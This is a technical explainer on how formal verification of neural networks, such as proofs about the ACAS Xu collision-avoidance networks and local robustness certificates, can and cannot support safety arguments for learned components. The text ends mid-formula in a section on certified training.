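# Formal verification results as evidence in safety arguments for learned components

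## Safety arguments and neural network verifiers

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to establish how a trained network behaves on every input in some range, including inputs nobody tested. Programs called verifiers search for these proofs. Much of the interest in them comes from aviation, driving and robotics, where engineers want to use learned components, meaning parts of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data, for safety-critical work. Before such a system goes into service, somebody has to make a written case, called a safety argument, that it is acceptably safe for its stated use. A verifier's proof can serve as evidence in a safety argument about an aircraft or a car, but it is awkward evidence because it concerns a mathematical function rather than the vehicle itself.

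### What a safety argument contains

Safety arguments are older than machine learning, and many industries already require them. SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), the work of a British club of safety engineers, defines the broader term "assurance case" as a "reasoned and compelling argument", backed by evidence, that a system will do what it is meant to do in the setting defined for it. A safety case is an assurance case about safety. It has an overall claim at the top, narrower claims underneath, and evidence at the bottom. A very small one, for an unmanned aircraft, might run:

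- Claim: on its approved routes, the aircraft is acceptably unlikely to come dangerously close to other traffic.
- Reasoning: take each kind of encounter in the hazard analysis separately, and show that the avoidance system handles it.
- Sub-claim: when another aircraft is straight ahead and closing, the avoidance network orders a turn.
- Evidence: a verifier's report that the network orders a turn for every input in the region representing such encounters.

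The top line is a hazard-level claim. A hazard is a state of the whole system that can lead to harm, here two aircraft flying too close together. In the sub-claim, "straight ahead and closing" describes two aircraft in the sky, but in the evidence it describes a box of numbers. The last two lines look almost identical, so it is easy to accept the step between them without checking it. The argument's writer has to add that the box covers the real encounters and that the sensors deliver the right numbers. Such statements, which the argument needs and the verifier does not prove, are supporting assumptions.

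*A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020) lists two notations as the most popular for drawing safety arguments. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) draws claims as "goals", reasoning as "strategies" and references to evidence as "solutions", with further symbols for context and assumptions. The other notation, which the safety consultancy Adelard developed and describes in *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)*, builds the same kind of tree from the three elements in its name. Drawing an argument in either notation does not make it any truer. SCSC warns that GSN only documents what an author asserts, and defines an assumption as an "intentionally unsubstantiated statement".

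### The verification query

A verifier treats a trained network as a function f and takes a question in a standard form: for every input x in an input region X, does the output f(x) lie in a set Y of acceptable outputs? *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) compares the conditions on x and f(x) to the pre-condition and post-condition of an ordinary program. If the verifier proves that the answer is yes, the verified property is the whole statement, including X and Y.

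A network small enough to check by hand shows what the work involves. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two hidden units of the commonest type, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, which passes a positive number through unchanged and turns a negative one into zero:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

y = h₁ − h₂

Let X be the square where both inputs lie between 0 and 1, and ask whether y is ever negative. The cheapest approach is interval bounding, which pushes ranges through the network one layer at a time:

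1. On the square, x₁ + x₂ lies in [0, 2] and x₁ − x₂ lies in [−1, 1].
2. The ReLUs replace negative values with zero, so h₁ lies in [0, 2] and h₂ in [0, 1].
3. The smallest h₁ minus the largest h₂ is −1, and the largest h₁ minus the smallest h₂ is 2, so y lies in [−1, 2].

The true range of y is narrower, [0, 2], so y is never negative. Where x₁ is at least x₂, both ReLUs pass their inputs through unchanged and y = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂. Where x₁ is smaller than x₂, h₂ is zero and y = x₁ + x₂. The interval calculation gave a wider range because it bounded h₁ and h₂ separately, without accounting for their shared inputs. Its lower bound combined h₁ = 0, which happens only at the input (0, 0), with h₂ = 1, which happens only at (1, 0).

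The interval [−1, 2] is an over-approximation, which means that it contains every true output but may also contain values that the network never produces. It is enough to prove that y never exceeds 3. It is not enough to prove that y is never negative, although that is true. It also cannot be used to prove that y never exceeds 1.5, which is false because the input (1, 1) gives y = 2. An input that violates a property is called a counterexample. When a property cannot be proved from the interval, the interval alone is not enough to determine whether the property is true or false.

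Better verifiers keep more information and split the problem when their bounds are too loose. α,β-CROWN, which won the field's annual competition in 2026, combines linear bound propagation with branch and bound (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). Linear bound propagation carries bounds forward as formulas in the inputs, so that shared terms can cancel. Branch and bound divides a hard query into easier ones, for instance by treating a ReLU's on and off states as separate cases. On the toy network, keeping the formulas and splitting once on the second ReLU gives exactly the two cases above and completes the proof.

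Splitting on an undecided ReLU can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 of them has up to 2³⁰⁰ cases. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that the general verification problem for ReLU networks is NP-complete, so a method that is fast on every network is unlikely. Typical queries are easier than the worst case. In their experiments on networks of 300 ReLUs, splits were nested at most 69 levels deep, because fixing some units often settled many others.

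### The answers a verifier can return

A verifier is sound if every property it reports as proved is true. It is complete if, given enough time and memory, it settles every query it accepts with either a proof or a counterexample. Interval bounding in exact arithmetic is sound but incomplete. The *Reluplex* algorithm is sound and complete in theory, but its implementation used floating-point arithmetic for speed, which removes the strict guarantee.

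Soundness matters far more than completeness for a safety argument, because an unsound verifier can introduce a false statement on which the rest of the argument depends. An incomplete verifier only leaves an engineer without evidence for some true properties.

In practice even a complete verifier runs against a clock. The competition defines an instance as a property, a network and a timeout, and a tool can finish in several ways:

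| Outcome | Meaning | Competition score |
|---|---|---|
| Holds | The tool reports a proof for the whole input region | 10 if correct |
| Violated | The tool reports a counterexample | 10 if correct |
| Timeout | The time limit arrived first | 0 |
| Unknown | The tool stopped without an answer, for example because its bounds were too loose | 0 |
| Incorrect result | The tool reported the wrong one of the first two | −150 |

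The penalty for a wrong answer is steep because a verifier that guesses does more harm than having none. Anyone can test a counterexample by running the network on that one input, but there is no such quick test for a claim that no counterexample exists. When tools disagree, Ladner and colleagues therefore put the burden of proof on the tool that reports a violation, and accept its answer only if its counterexample works. A timeout or an "unknown" should carry no weight in a safety argument, since a long search can fail to find a counterexample because the query is hard, even if the network is unsafe.

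### ACAS Xu

Much of the research on verifiers has used one test case, a set of small networks from ACAS Xu, the version of the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X for unmanned aircraft. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes such systems as the last layer of protection in the air, after flight planning and airspace design, and then air traffic control and the pilot's own lookout. A collision avoidance system is most active in the final minute before an impending collision. The aircraft carrying the system is called the ownship, and the aircraft it must avoid is the intruder. ACAS Xu can advise turns as well as climbs and descents, but the networks deal only with turns.

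The original turning logic was a table that scored every advisory at every point of a fine grid of situations. Its designers computed the scores with dynamic programming, which works backwards from the consequences of decisions, and the table took up hundreds of gigabytes. Thinning it by a factor of 180 still left 120 million situations and more than 2 gigabytes, but the logic had to fit in under about 120 megabytes to run on older certified flight hardware. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, trained a network to reproduce the scores. One large network needed only 2.4 megabytes but took fifty times as long to consult as the table. They then divided the work among 45 small networks, only one of which runs for a given situation, and this was slightly faster than the table.

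The system takes seven inputs. The ranges below are the ones that Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, give for its operation:

| Input | Meaning | Range |
|---|---|---|
| ρ | Distance from ownship to intruder | 0 to 60,760 ft |
| θ | Angle to the intruder, relative to the ownship's heading | −π to π |
| ψ | Heading of the intruder, relative to the ownship's | −π to π |
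| v_own | Speed of the ownship | 100 to 1,200 ft/s |
| v_int | Speed of the intruder | 0 to 1,200 ft/s |
| τ | Time until loss of vertical separation | nine values, 0 to 100 s |
| a_prev | Previous advisory | five values |

The last two variables select one of 45 networks (nine values of one times five of the other), and the first five are the network's inputs. The network outputs a score for each of five advisories: clear of conflict, which means no turn; weak left and weak right, at 1.5 degrees per second; and strong left and strong right, at 3 degrees per second. In the networks that verification researchers use, the advisory with the lowest score is chosen. These networks differ slightly from the ones Julian and colleagues describe, with six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs rather than layers of 45.

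The hazard is a near mid-air collision. *NMAC* (2022), an entry in the aviation safety reference SKYbrary, defines this as two aircraft within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, a definition taken from the standard for the older system on today's airliners. The networks receive the time τ instead of altitude, so Bak and Tran define a state as unsafe when horizontal separation is less than 500 feet and τ is zero.

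In 10 million simulated encounters, Julian and colleagues estimated the probability of a near mid-air collision at 1.451 in 10,000 with the final networks and 1.472 in 10,000 with the table. This result is encouraging, but it comes from a sample. They noted that simulation could not guarantee correct behaviour in every possible state, and proposed formal verification for that purpose. The networks are a compression of an early prototype. The algorithms of ACAS Xu itself are in a separate standard, EUROCAE's *ED-275 Vol. II*, and a proof or counterexample for the networks does not apply to them.

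### Three kinds of result

A network is locally robust at a given input if its decision stays the same for every input within a set distance of that one. *Reluplex* defines this region as a small box around the point, in which every input value can change by up to δ at once. At one of the five points tested on an ACAS Xu network, the verifier proved that the advisory stays the same for δ = 0.025 and found a counterexample for δ = 0.05, so the largest δ for which the network is robust at that point lies between these values.

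An output-range bound is a proved limit on a network's outputs over an input region, usually one meaningful to an engineer. The toy query about negative outputs is an example. One such property for ACAS Xu is that when an intruder is far away and much slower than the ownship, the score for "clear of conflict" should stay below a fixed threshold, because a high score counts against advising no maneuver. *Reluplex* reports a proof for 41 of the networks and a timeout for the other four.

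Closed-loop reachability analysis combines the network with a plant model, the equations for the physical process under control, which here is the motion of the aircraft. The analysis starts from a set of possible positions, headings and speeds, works out every advisory the network could issue there, uses the equations to move the aircraft forward until the next advisory is due, and repeats. The resulting set contains every state the modelled system can enter. If it contains no near mid-air collision, none can happen in the model within the period the analysis covers. Bak and Tran ran the calculation in reverse, from the collisions back towards the states that lead to them. They call properties of a single network execution "open-loop" and point out that satisfying them does not prove the system safe, because the network runs again every second and may replace a correct turn advisory with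 different advice before the aircraft have passed each other.

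## From a proved property to a claim about a hazard

One of the ACAS Xu properties in *Reluplex* concerns an intruder that is directly ahead and closing. Everywhere in that region, the score for "clear of conflict" must not be the lowest of the five, so the network always orders a turn there. *Reluplex* reports a proof for all 42 of the networks it tries. To get from that proof to a hazard-level claim about collisions, a safety argument needs six supporting assumptions:

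| Link | General assumption | For the ACAS Xu property |
|---|---|---|
| Property to requirement | The formal property captures the component's safety requirement | The numbers in the query match what engineers mean by "directly ahead", "closing" and "turn" |
| Requirement to hazard | Meeting the requirement prevents the component's contribution to the hazard | A turn in these situations keeps the aircraft apart |
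| Coverage | The input region covers the operational design domain (the conditions under which the system is designed and permitted to work), or something else handles the remainder | Dangerous head-on encounters produce inputs inside the region, or other proofs, tests or a backup system deal with them |
| Environment model | Any model of the environment is adequate | The equations behind "a turn is enough" describe real aircraft |
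| Verifier | The verifier is sound | The reported proof is correct |
| Deployment | The deployed program behaves like the verified network | The flight computer picks the same advisory as the network that the verifier analysed |

The verifier does not establish any of the six, including its own soundness. If one of them fails, the hazard-level claim may still be true, but the proof no longer supports it.

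Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) write part of this chain as three lemmas in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*. An embedding e turns physical quantities into numerical inputs for a network f, an unembedding u turns the network's numerical outputs into a decision, and a conventional program s uses that decision.

1. The network f has the network property. This is the verifier's job.
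2. Any network with the network property, once wrapped in e and u, has the solution property, a statement in physical terms.
3. Any component with the solution property gives the program s the program property.

Because of the word "any", engineers who retrain the network have to repeat only the first proof. However, the lemmas are only about the program, so they do not by themselves show that the aircraft will avoid a collision.

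### From feet and radians to network inputs

The words "directly ahead and closing" have to become numbers, first in physical units and then in the units that the network uses. *Reluplex* fixes them as a box, with one range for each input. The networks take rescaled inputs: the scaling published with them subtracts one constant from each value and divides by another. For the distance ρ, in feet, the rule is

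scaled distance = (ρ − 19,791.091) / 60,261

and the whole box becomes:

| Input | Physical range | Scaled range |
|---|---|---|
| ρ, distance to the intruder | 1,500 to 1,800 ft | −0.3035 to −0.2986 |
| θ, angle to the intruder | −0.06 to 0.06 rad | −0.0095 to 0.0095 |
| ψ, relative heading of the intruder | 3.10 to π rad | 0.4934 to 0.5 |
| v_own, speed of the ownship | 980 to 1,200 ft/s | 0.3 to 0.5 |
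| v_int, speed of the intruder | 960 to 1,200 ft/s | 0.3 to 0.5 |

Verifiers commonly read such a box from a file written in VNN-LIB, a standard query language, and the network from a separate file. VNN-LIB can only express a search for a solution, so the writer has to negate the property and describe a counterexample, which is an input in the box for which the "clear of conflict" score is no higher than any other score.

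Mistakes at this stage are easy to make and hard to notice. The lower limit for the heading is closer to 0.49338, so a writer who enters the rounded value 0.4934 leaves a small range of headings out of the proof. A writer who swaps an upper and a lower limit creates an empty box, over which every property is trivially true, so the verifier reports a proof. Cordeiro and colleagues add that VNN-LIB has no formally defined semantics, which makes it difficult to check that a query means what its writer intended. Length also makes checking harder, since a robustness property that takes one line of mathematics can take a couple of thousand lines of VNN-LIB for an image network.

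Some quantities do not translate well into ranges. An input that means "yes" or "no" may reach the network as 1 or 0, but the query is easiest to write if it also allows every value in between. A proof over this wider range still covers the two real values, but a counterexample at 0.97 may not correspond to any real input. Vehicle, an experimental specification language that Cordeiro and colleagues describe, lets engineers state the property in the terms of the problem, together with e and u, and generates the low-level queries automatically.

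A specification can be wrong even when it is translated correctly. *Software Verification and System Assurance* (Rushby, 2009) calls plainly wrong specifications the dominant hazard in formal verification generally, and recommends "challenging" them with statements that should follow and statements that should fail. For ACAS Xu, an engineer could scale a recorded head-on encounter and confirm that it falls inside the box. She could also submit a property that should be false and confirm that the verifier finds a counterexample.

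### Why the turn does not prevent the collision

Suppose the translation is perfect. A little arithmetic shows how far the property still is from collision avoidance. Inside the box the two aircraft fly almost straight at each other, with a combined speed of at least 1,940 feet per second. From the far edge, at 1,800 feet, they reach their closest point within 0.93 seconds. At 980 feet per second, a strong turn (3 degrees, or 0.052 radians, per second) moves the ownship sideways in that time by about

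½ × 980 × 0.052 × 0.93² ≈ 22 feet.

That is far short of the 500 feet needed to avoid a near mid-air collision. The box includes intruders off the nose, but only by about 108 feet at this distance. If the aircraft have already lost vertical separation and the intruder holds its course, every state in the box leads to a near mid-air collision whichever way the ownship turns, even though the property is true.

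To gain 500 feet of separation from an exactly head-on start at these speeds, the ownship would have to hold a strong turn for about 4.4 seconds, so it would have to start turning more than 8,500 feet away. The proof does not cover that distance. The proved property is also open-loop, so the network could still reverse the turn a second later.

Even among encounters at exactly these speeds and angles, fewer than one in six ever produces an input inside the box if the timing of the network's runs is random. The distance between the aircraft shrinks by at least 1,940 feet from one run to the next, and the box is only 300 feet deep.

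Extending the box to cover all distances would not fix this. An intruder 10 nautical miles away with plenty of vertical separation is no reason to turn, so a correct network would violate the property. A requirement that prevents the hazard has to identify the situations where a turn is both necessary and early enough, specify its direction, and constrain the advisories that follow. This is not a criticism of *Reluplex*, which used the properties to test a verifier. This property is adequate as a check that a network has learned something sensible.

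In *Assurance Argument Patterns and Processes for Machine Learning in Safety-Related Systems*, Picardi, Paterson and colleagues place the claim that a learned component meets its requirements beside claims about its integration, its monitoring in operation and its later updates. The argument that the component's contribution to system safety is acceptable needs all of these claims.

### Requirements for control and for perception

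ACAS Xu is an easy case because engineers can state both its inputs and its hazard in physical units. *Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) gives a similarly compact requirement for an automated emergency brake. If S is a set of known safe states and EB is the braking manoeuvre, the requirement is EB(S) ⊆ S, meaning that braking from a state in S leaves the car in S. The formula assumes that someone can identify S, which takes most of the effort, but engineers can at least describe S using positions and speeds.

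A camera network receives pixels, about six million numbers for one high-definition colour frame. No known formula over those numbers is true exactly when the frame shows a pedestrian, and if there were one, it could replace the network. Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, describe "pedestrian" as an emergent phenomenon relative to the pixels. They call the resulting problem a "semantic gap", in which people's intentions for a system are more varied than its written specification. For example, it may be unclear whether someone on a scooter or lying in the road counts as a pedestrian. One of their remedies is to set a less ambitious goal by requiring the system to detect every obstacle, human or not, and restricting the conditions in which it operates.

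The query's input region is no easier to specify. Ideally it would contain the images that the camera will actually produce, but Cordeiro and colleagues point out that this set usually has no precise mathematical definition. The common substitute is a collection of small regions, one around each training image. The specification then depends on a dataset and its human labels, so a proof can confirm that the network's output matches a wrong label.

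In *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) use a stop-sign detector to show how a requirement changes when it is applied to a network. One requirement from their vehicle-level analysis is to place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. The network draws boxes on an image, so the developers measure how much a predicted box overlaps the true one. They require a mean average precision of at least 0.90, a score that combines missed signs, false detections and poor placement.

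Paterson and colleagues propose justifying the threshold by showing that every box with too little overlap also breaks the 1.2-metre limit. The safety argument requires the converse, that every box that breaks the limit has too little overlap. Even then, a detector could average 0.90 while placing some signs badly.

### Fetzer's objection

Even a perfect specification would leave a gap between the proof and the machine. The philosopher James Fetzer made this a general objection in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). He argued that a proof applies to a program as a mathematical object running on an abstract machine, while a physical computer is a causal system whose behavior can only be established by observation. On his view, no proof can guarantee what a program will do when someone runs it.

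According to Rushby, most people working in formal verification were unmoved because they already knew about these hazards. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) quotes the computer scientist Cliff Jones, who had conceded even more. In his view, we can prove at most that a program satisfies a formal specification, and mathematics cannot settle whether the specification is useful. Jones and Fetzer are both correct, but Jones's concession concerns the step from a property to a requirement, while Fetzer's objection concerns the environment model and the deployed program.

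The objection is decisive against the claim that a proof guarantees something about a physical system. It has less force against a safety argument, which needs only good enough reasons. Structural engineers also calculate with models of bridges, and their calculations are still useful. Rushby recommends testing the program on its real platform, with test cases generated from the formal specification, to check some of what the proof cannot cover. He rejects both ignoring the hazards and making heroic efforts to eliminate them. An assessor should estimate how likely each hazard is to have undermined the proof, and reduce that likelihood to a level that suits the risk.

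### Adding up the doubts

The arithmetic for combining such estimates is short. Suppose that the proof and the assumptions A₁ to Aₙ together entail a claim C. Then C can be false only if at least one assumption is false, and the probability that at least one is false cannot exceed the sum of the separate probabilities:

P(not C) ≤ P(not A₁) + P(not A₂) + … + P(not Aₙ)

For an illustration, imagine that engineers have repaired the ACAS Xu argument with a better property and a larger region, and that assessors hold these doubts:

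| Assumption | Doubt |
|---|---|
| The formal property captures the requirement | 0.05 |
| Meeting the requirement prevents the contribution to the hazard, including any doubt about the model of aircraft motion | 0.02 |
| The input region covers the operational design domain, or something else handles the remainder | 0.02 |
| The deployed program behaves like the verified network | 0.01 |
| The verifier is sound | 0.001 |
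| Sum | 0.101 |

The assessors can therefore be at least 89.9 percent confident in C. This bound holds regardless of how the doubts depend on each other. If they were independent, the probability that all five assumptions hold would be the product of the five confidences, 0.902, which is only slightly higher. Halving the doubt about the property would lower the total doubt in the table to 0.076, while a perfect verifier would lower it only to 0.100.

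The listed assumptions must entail the conclusion, because the sum leaves out doubt about any assumption missing from the list. An argument built on the original ACAS Xu box might have reached the same reassuring 0.101 if nobody had worked out how far an aircraft can turn in a second.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, give both the sum and the product but no longer recommend either for general use. Both rules produce very low confidence at the top of a large argument and take little account of its structure. Every extra sub-claim counts as one more thing that can go wrong, even when it is a second, different reason to believe the same conclusion. This criticism does not apply to a bare chain in which every assumption is necessary, but it would if the engineers added, say, a large programme of flight tests.

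Rushby reports that when researchers mechanically checked a group of specifications written in the formal language Z, some of them of industrial significance, they found flaws in most. A doubt of 0.05 therefore looks optimistic for a specification that nobody has challenged. Flaws don't always matter, though. Other people have found errors in Rushby's own specifications, and none of them invalidated a theorem. From personal experience, he ranks wrong formalisation as the largest concern, gaps in the analysis next, and unsound tools a distant third, which is roughly the order of the illustrative doubts.

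He also believes that, after careful challenges, an assessor could put the doubt about the formal statements at around 10⁻⁴, with a similar figure for gaps in the analysis and 10⁻⁵ or less for the tools. These figures are judgements about small, simple safety monitors in conventional software, and nothing comparable supports such low figures for a learned component.

Even if well founded, the figure of 0.101 would measure how unsure the assessors are that the argument is right, not how often encounters go wrong. Rushby connects the two by pessimistically assuming that imperfect software fails every time, so the probability of failure on any one demand is at most the probability of imperfection. A limit of 0.101 per demand is useless on its own for aviation, where requirements for catastrophic failures are around 10⁻⁹ per hour.

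Confidence that a system has no critical faults can be a starting point for a claim about its failure rate. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that testing alone would take around 115,000 years to support a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, because n hours without failure give only about a 50 percent chance of n more. If assessors begin with 95 percent confidence that there are no such faults, the same n hours suggest that another 10n will probably pass without a critical failure.

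People who build safety cases disagree about whether to use numbers. Bloomfield and Rushby give an example for each side. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, officials interpreted the phrase "fair chance" differently, and a number might have prevented that. Before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, managers relied on quantified risk estimates while engineers had serious qualitative worries about the seals in cold weather. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) reports significant doubt among practitioners about absolute probabilities of confidence, but uses a quantitative method to make comparisons.

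One alternative is to count reasons for doubt instead of assigning probabilities. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a "Baconian" notation in which an argument with five recorded reasons for doubt, three of them resolved, scores 3|5. This score can't be mistaken for a failure rate, but it gives a wrong specification the same weight as a minor tool defect. For a chain like the ACAS Xu one, the sum can defensibly be used only to show which doubt dominates and to discourage assessors from treating a mathematical proof of the lowest-level claim as near-certainty about the top-level claim.

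### Where the assumptions go in a written argument

If the numbers are uncertain, the argument must depend mainly on the written reasons behind them. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a process developed by Paterson and colleagues, provides templates in Goal Structuring Notation for a complete argument about a learned component. When the evidence is a formal proof, the template requires engineers to provide the result and justify that the formal properties represent the intent of the safety requirement in its operating environment. They must also support a claim that the formal model represents both the network and that environment.

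These two entries cover most of the chain. The step from requirement to hazard appears higher up, as an assumption that the system safety process has identified the right requirements. A safety team could therefore complete every box of an AMLAS argument for the original ACAS Xu property and still miss the problem with the turn, unless somebody examined that assumption. The verification template also has no separate entry for the soundness of the verifier.

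In *Evidence Arguments for Using Formal Methods in Software Certification*, Denney and Pai object to safety cases that cite a verification tool's output as a black box, because a reader cannot tell whether to trust the output or whether it suits the claim. Their software instead generates an argument from the verification itself. Their example starts with the claim that, in an unmanned aircraft's autopilot, the code computing an aileron control value during descent is correct. An engineer first records how this informal claim becomes a formal one. A code analysis tool then breaks the formal claim into smaller conditions, and the generated argument links each condition to its proof and to the prover that produced it.

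For conventional code, this lets a reviewer trace a requirement to individual lines. A reviewer would learn less from a proof about a neural network, because its sub-cases are combinations of active and inactive ReLUs, which don't correspond to any requirement an engineer would recognise. The record of how the informal claim became a formal one would still be as useful as it is for conventional code.

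Burton and Herd provide a way to sort the doubts. They start from a safety contract, A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i)): for every input i that meets the assumptions A, the output of the model M must meet the guarantees G. This has the same form as a verification query, but developers often cannot measure G directly. They measure other properties instead, such as robustness, and hypothesise that these are connected with G. Burton and Herd then ask for separate confidence in three kinds of assertion, following an earlier scheme by Hawkins and colleagues:

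- asserted context, such as the description of the operating environment
- asserted solution, meaning the validity and integrity of the evidence
- asserted inference, meaning the reasoning from the evidence to the claim

A proof can be flawless evidence that a property holds while the inference from that property to a claim about a hazard remains weak. For the ACAS Xu property, the weak step is from showing that the network commands a turn to claiming that the two aircraft stay clear of each other. Burton and Herd urge researchers who propose new safety metrics to state this inference explicitly, because otherwise the uncertainty stays in the argument.

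Bloomfield and Rushby's framework, Assurance 2.0, sets the strictest requirements. A formal result enters the safety argument in two steps. The first claim states what was measured, for instance that a named verifier reported a proof for a named network. The second states a useful conclusion drawn from that measurement, for instance that the network orders a turn in certain encounters. Each step can have a side-claim stating the conditions under which its reasoning is valid, such as that a model is faithful or a tool is trustworthy. Every step above the evidence must be deductive. If the sub-claims only "strongly suggest" the conclusion, either the reasoning is wrong or a sub-claim is missing.

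For the ACAS Xu property, this rule would require someone to write down the claim that "a turn ordered inside this box is early enough to keep the aircraft apart", which a reviewer with a calculator could reject in a few minutes. However, Assurance 2.0 is intended mainly for traditional software and presumes a near-complete understanding of how a system works. Nobody has that understanding of a trained network. A verified property is a partial substitute because it lets engineers know what the network does across a region, but not how it does it.

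Burton and Herd think a convincing safety argument may be possible even for a network that nobody can interpret, provided the task is well defined and fairly simple. They consider such an argument inconceivable with current methods when the environment, the task and the system are all highly uncertain. A collision avoidance network with five numerical inputs is an example of the first case, and a pedestrian detector for unrestricted city traffic is an example of the second.

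## What a local robustness proof supports

Nobody can write a complete specification for a camera network, but local robustness is easy to specify. An engineer who cannot define a pedestrian can still require that a tiny change to a photograph leaves the network's answer the same. That query needs only an input, a distance and an answer, which helps explain why so much verification research concerns this property. The results are harder to use in safety arguments, which are seldom about tiny changes to particular photographs.

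### Stability and correctness

A classifier f gives every class a score, and its answer, class(x), is the class with the highest score. The region around an input x contains every input x′ in which no single value has moved by more than a radius ε:

B(x, ε) = {x′ : |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every i}

Researchers call this region a ball, although its shape is a cube. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, define local robustness by comparison with the network's own answer:

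class(x′) = class(x) for every x′ in B(x, ε)

Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, compare with the correct label y instead:

class(x′) = y for every x′ in B(x, ε)

A proof that uses the network's own answer as the reference label shows only that the answer is stable. CIFAR-10, for example, is a standard set of small colour photographs in ten equally common classes. A network that answers "ship" to every image is robust at every radius on the whole test set, but right on only a tenth of it. If a more realistic network mistakes a lorry for a car in one photograph, a verifier may well prove that it makes the same mistake on every slightly altered copy.

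A proof that every point in the ball around x receives the label y also shows that the network classifies x correctly, because x is in the ball. But the proof establishes correctness only near x, and only if y is the right label for the whole ball.

The calculation is almost the same for both definitions. The verifier looks for a lower bound on the smallest margin by which the required class beats any other:

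m = min [f_y(x′) − f_j(x′)], over all x′ in B(x, ε) and all classes j ≠ y

A bound above zero completes the proof. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and that a verifier proves robust. Papers report it next to standard accuracy, which is the share of unaltered test inputs that the network classifies correctly.

### How much the balls cover

A proof around one input covers very little of the input space. MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, has images of 784 grey values, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A ball of radius 0.1 is a cube with sides of at most 0.2, so the fraction of the space that it fills is at most

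0.2⁷⁸⁴ ≈ 10⁻⁵⁴⁸

Balls around all 10,000 test images would together fill at most 10⁻⁵⁴⁴.

A region that occupies a minute fraction of the space could in principle still contain most of the images that a system meets, because nearly all of the space consists of images that look like static, which no scanner will ever produce. For MNIST, there is direct evidence that these balls don't. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, measured the distance from each test image to its nearest neighbour and found that even the closest pair are 0.33 apart. A ball of radius 0.1, or even 0.3, around one test image therefore contains no other test image. If an engineer proved robustness at either radius around half of the test set and then ran the network on the other half, none of the new images would fall inside a proved ball.

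The number of local proofs needed to cover a network's input space grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Each of the five inputs to an ACAS Xu network spans about one unit after scaling. Boxes of radius 0.025 have sides of 0.05, so covering one network's input space would take about 20⁵, or 3.2 million, of them. Verifying that many boxes would take a lot of computation but is conceivable. MNIST images have 784 inputs, and covering their space with balls of radius 0.1 would take about 10⁵⁴⁸ balls.

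### Changes that pixel distance does not describe

The ball is also a poor match for the changes that matter to a camera. Radii for colour images are usually multiples of 1/255, the step between neighbouring brightness levels. A radius of 2/255 lets every colour value change by up to two levels, which is hard to see. Brightening the whole image by three levels takes it outside the ball. Shifting it sideways by one pixel does too, because values along a sharp edge jump from dark to light. Fog, glare and a new viewpoint change many values by far more than that, yet a driver still recognises the sign.

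Ladner and colleagues describe a traffic-sign network whose developers used German photographs. It classifies 96.45 percent of German signs correctly. On signs from other countries, restricted to types that also appear in the German set, its accuracy is 88.17 percent for Belgium and 81.50 percent for China. Proofs covering changes of up to two or three brightness levels around German photographs would not have revealed this drop.

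Verifiers can handle other kinds of change if someone first reduces the change to a few numbers. MetaRoom, a benchmark in the 2026 competition, does this for camera motion in indoor robotics:

1. The developers start from a dense three-dimensional map of points in a room.
2. They compute what the camera would see as it moves along one axis or rotates about another.
3. For each pixel, they record the lowest and highest value that occurs during the movement.
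4. A verifier tries to prove that the network names the same object for every image within those limits.

The movements are around 10⁻⁵ metres or 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ degrees. A robot driving at one metre per second covers that distance in ten microseconds. The difficulty probably arises partly because the box lets each pixel vary independently, so it also contains many images that no camera position would produce.

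Another benchmark puts a generative network in front of a digit classifier. The generative network takes an image and a few numbers that describe a shear (a sideways slant) and produces the slanted image. The verifier analyses both networks as one. The input region then describes a change that people recognise, but the safety argument must also assume that the generative network produces the slants that occur in reality.

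### Certified accuracy in 2026

For ordinary pixel balls, the 2026 competition report gives a good picture of the state of the art. Ladner and colleagues list six image classifiers that the benchmark's proposer trained to be easy to verify. He then ran α,β-CROWN on all 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Two of the CIFAR-10 networks have the same design, and each was the subject of queries at a different radius. The counts below follow from the published percentages:

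| Result for the test image | Radius 2/255 | Radius 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, with a proof of robustness | 6,604 | 3,549 |
| Correct, but the verifier ran out of time | 658 | 134 |
| Correct, but a counterexample exists | 1,092 | 2,036 |
| Wrong before any change | 1,646 | 4,281 |
| **Standard accuracy** | 83.54% | 57.19% |
| **Certified accuracy** | 66.04% | 35.49% |

Certified accuracy is a lower bound on the share of images for which the network is both correct and robust. At a radius of 2/255, that share is between 66.04 and 72.62 percent, because 658 cases are undecided. At 8/255, about 3 percent of the brightness range, the network is provably correct and robust on just over a third of the images. On TinyImageNet, a harder set with 200 classes, the best of the six networks has a certified accuracy of 28.35 percent at a radius of 1/255.

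These figures depend on certified training, in which the developer builds verification into the training process. The networks in the benchmark minimise a weighted sum of two losses (measures of error):

loss = α × L_ver + (1 − α) × L_adv

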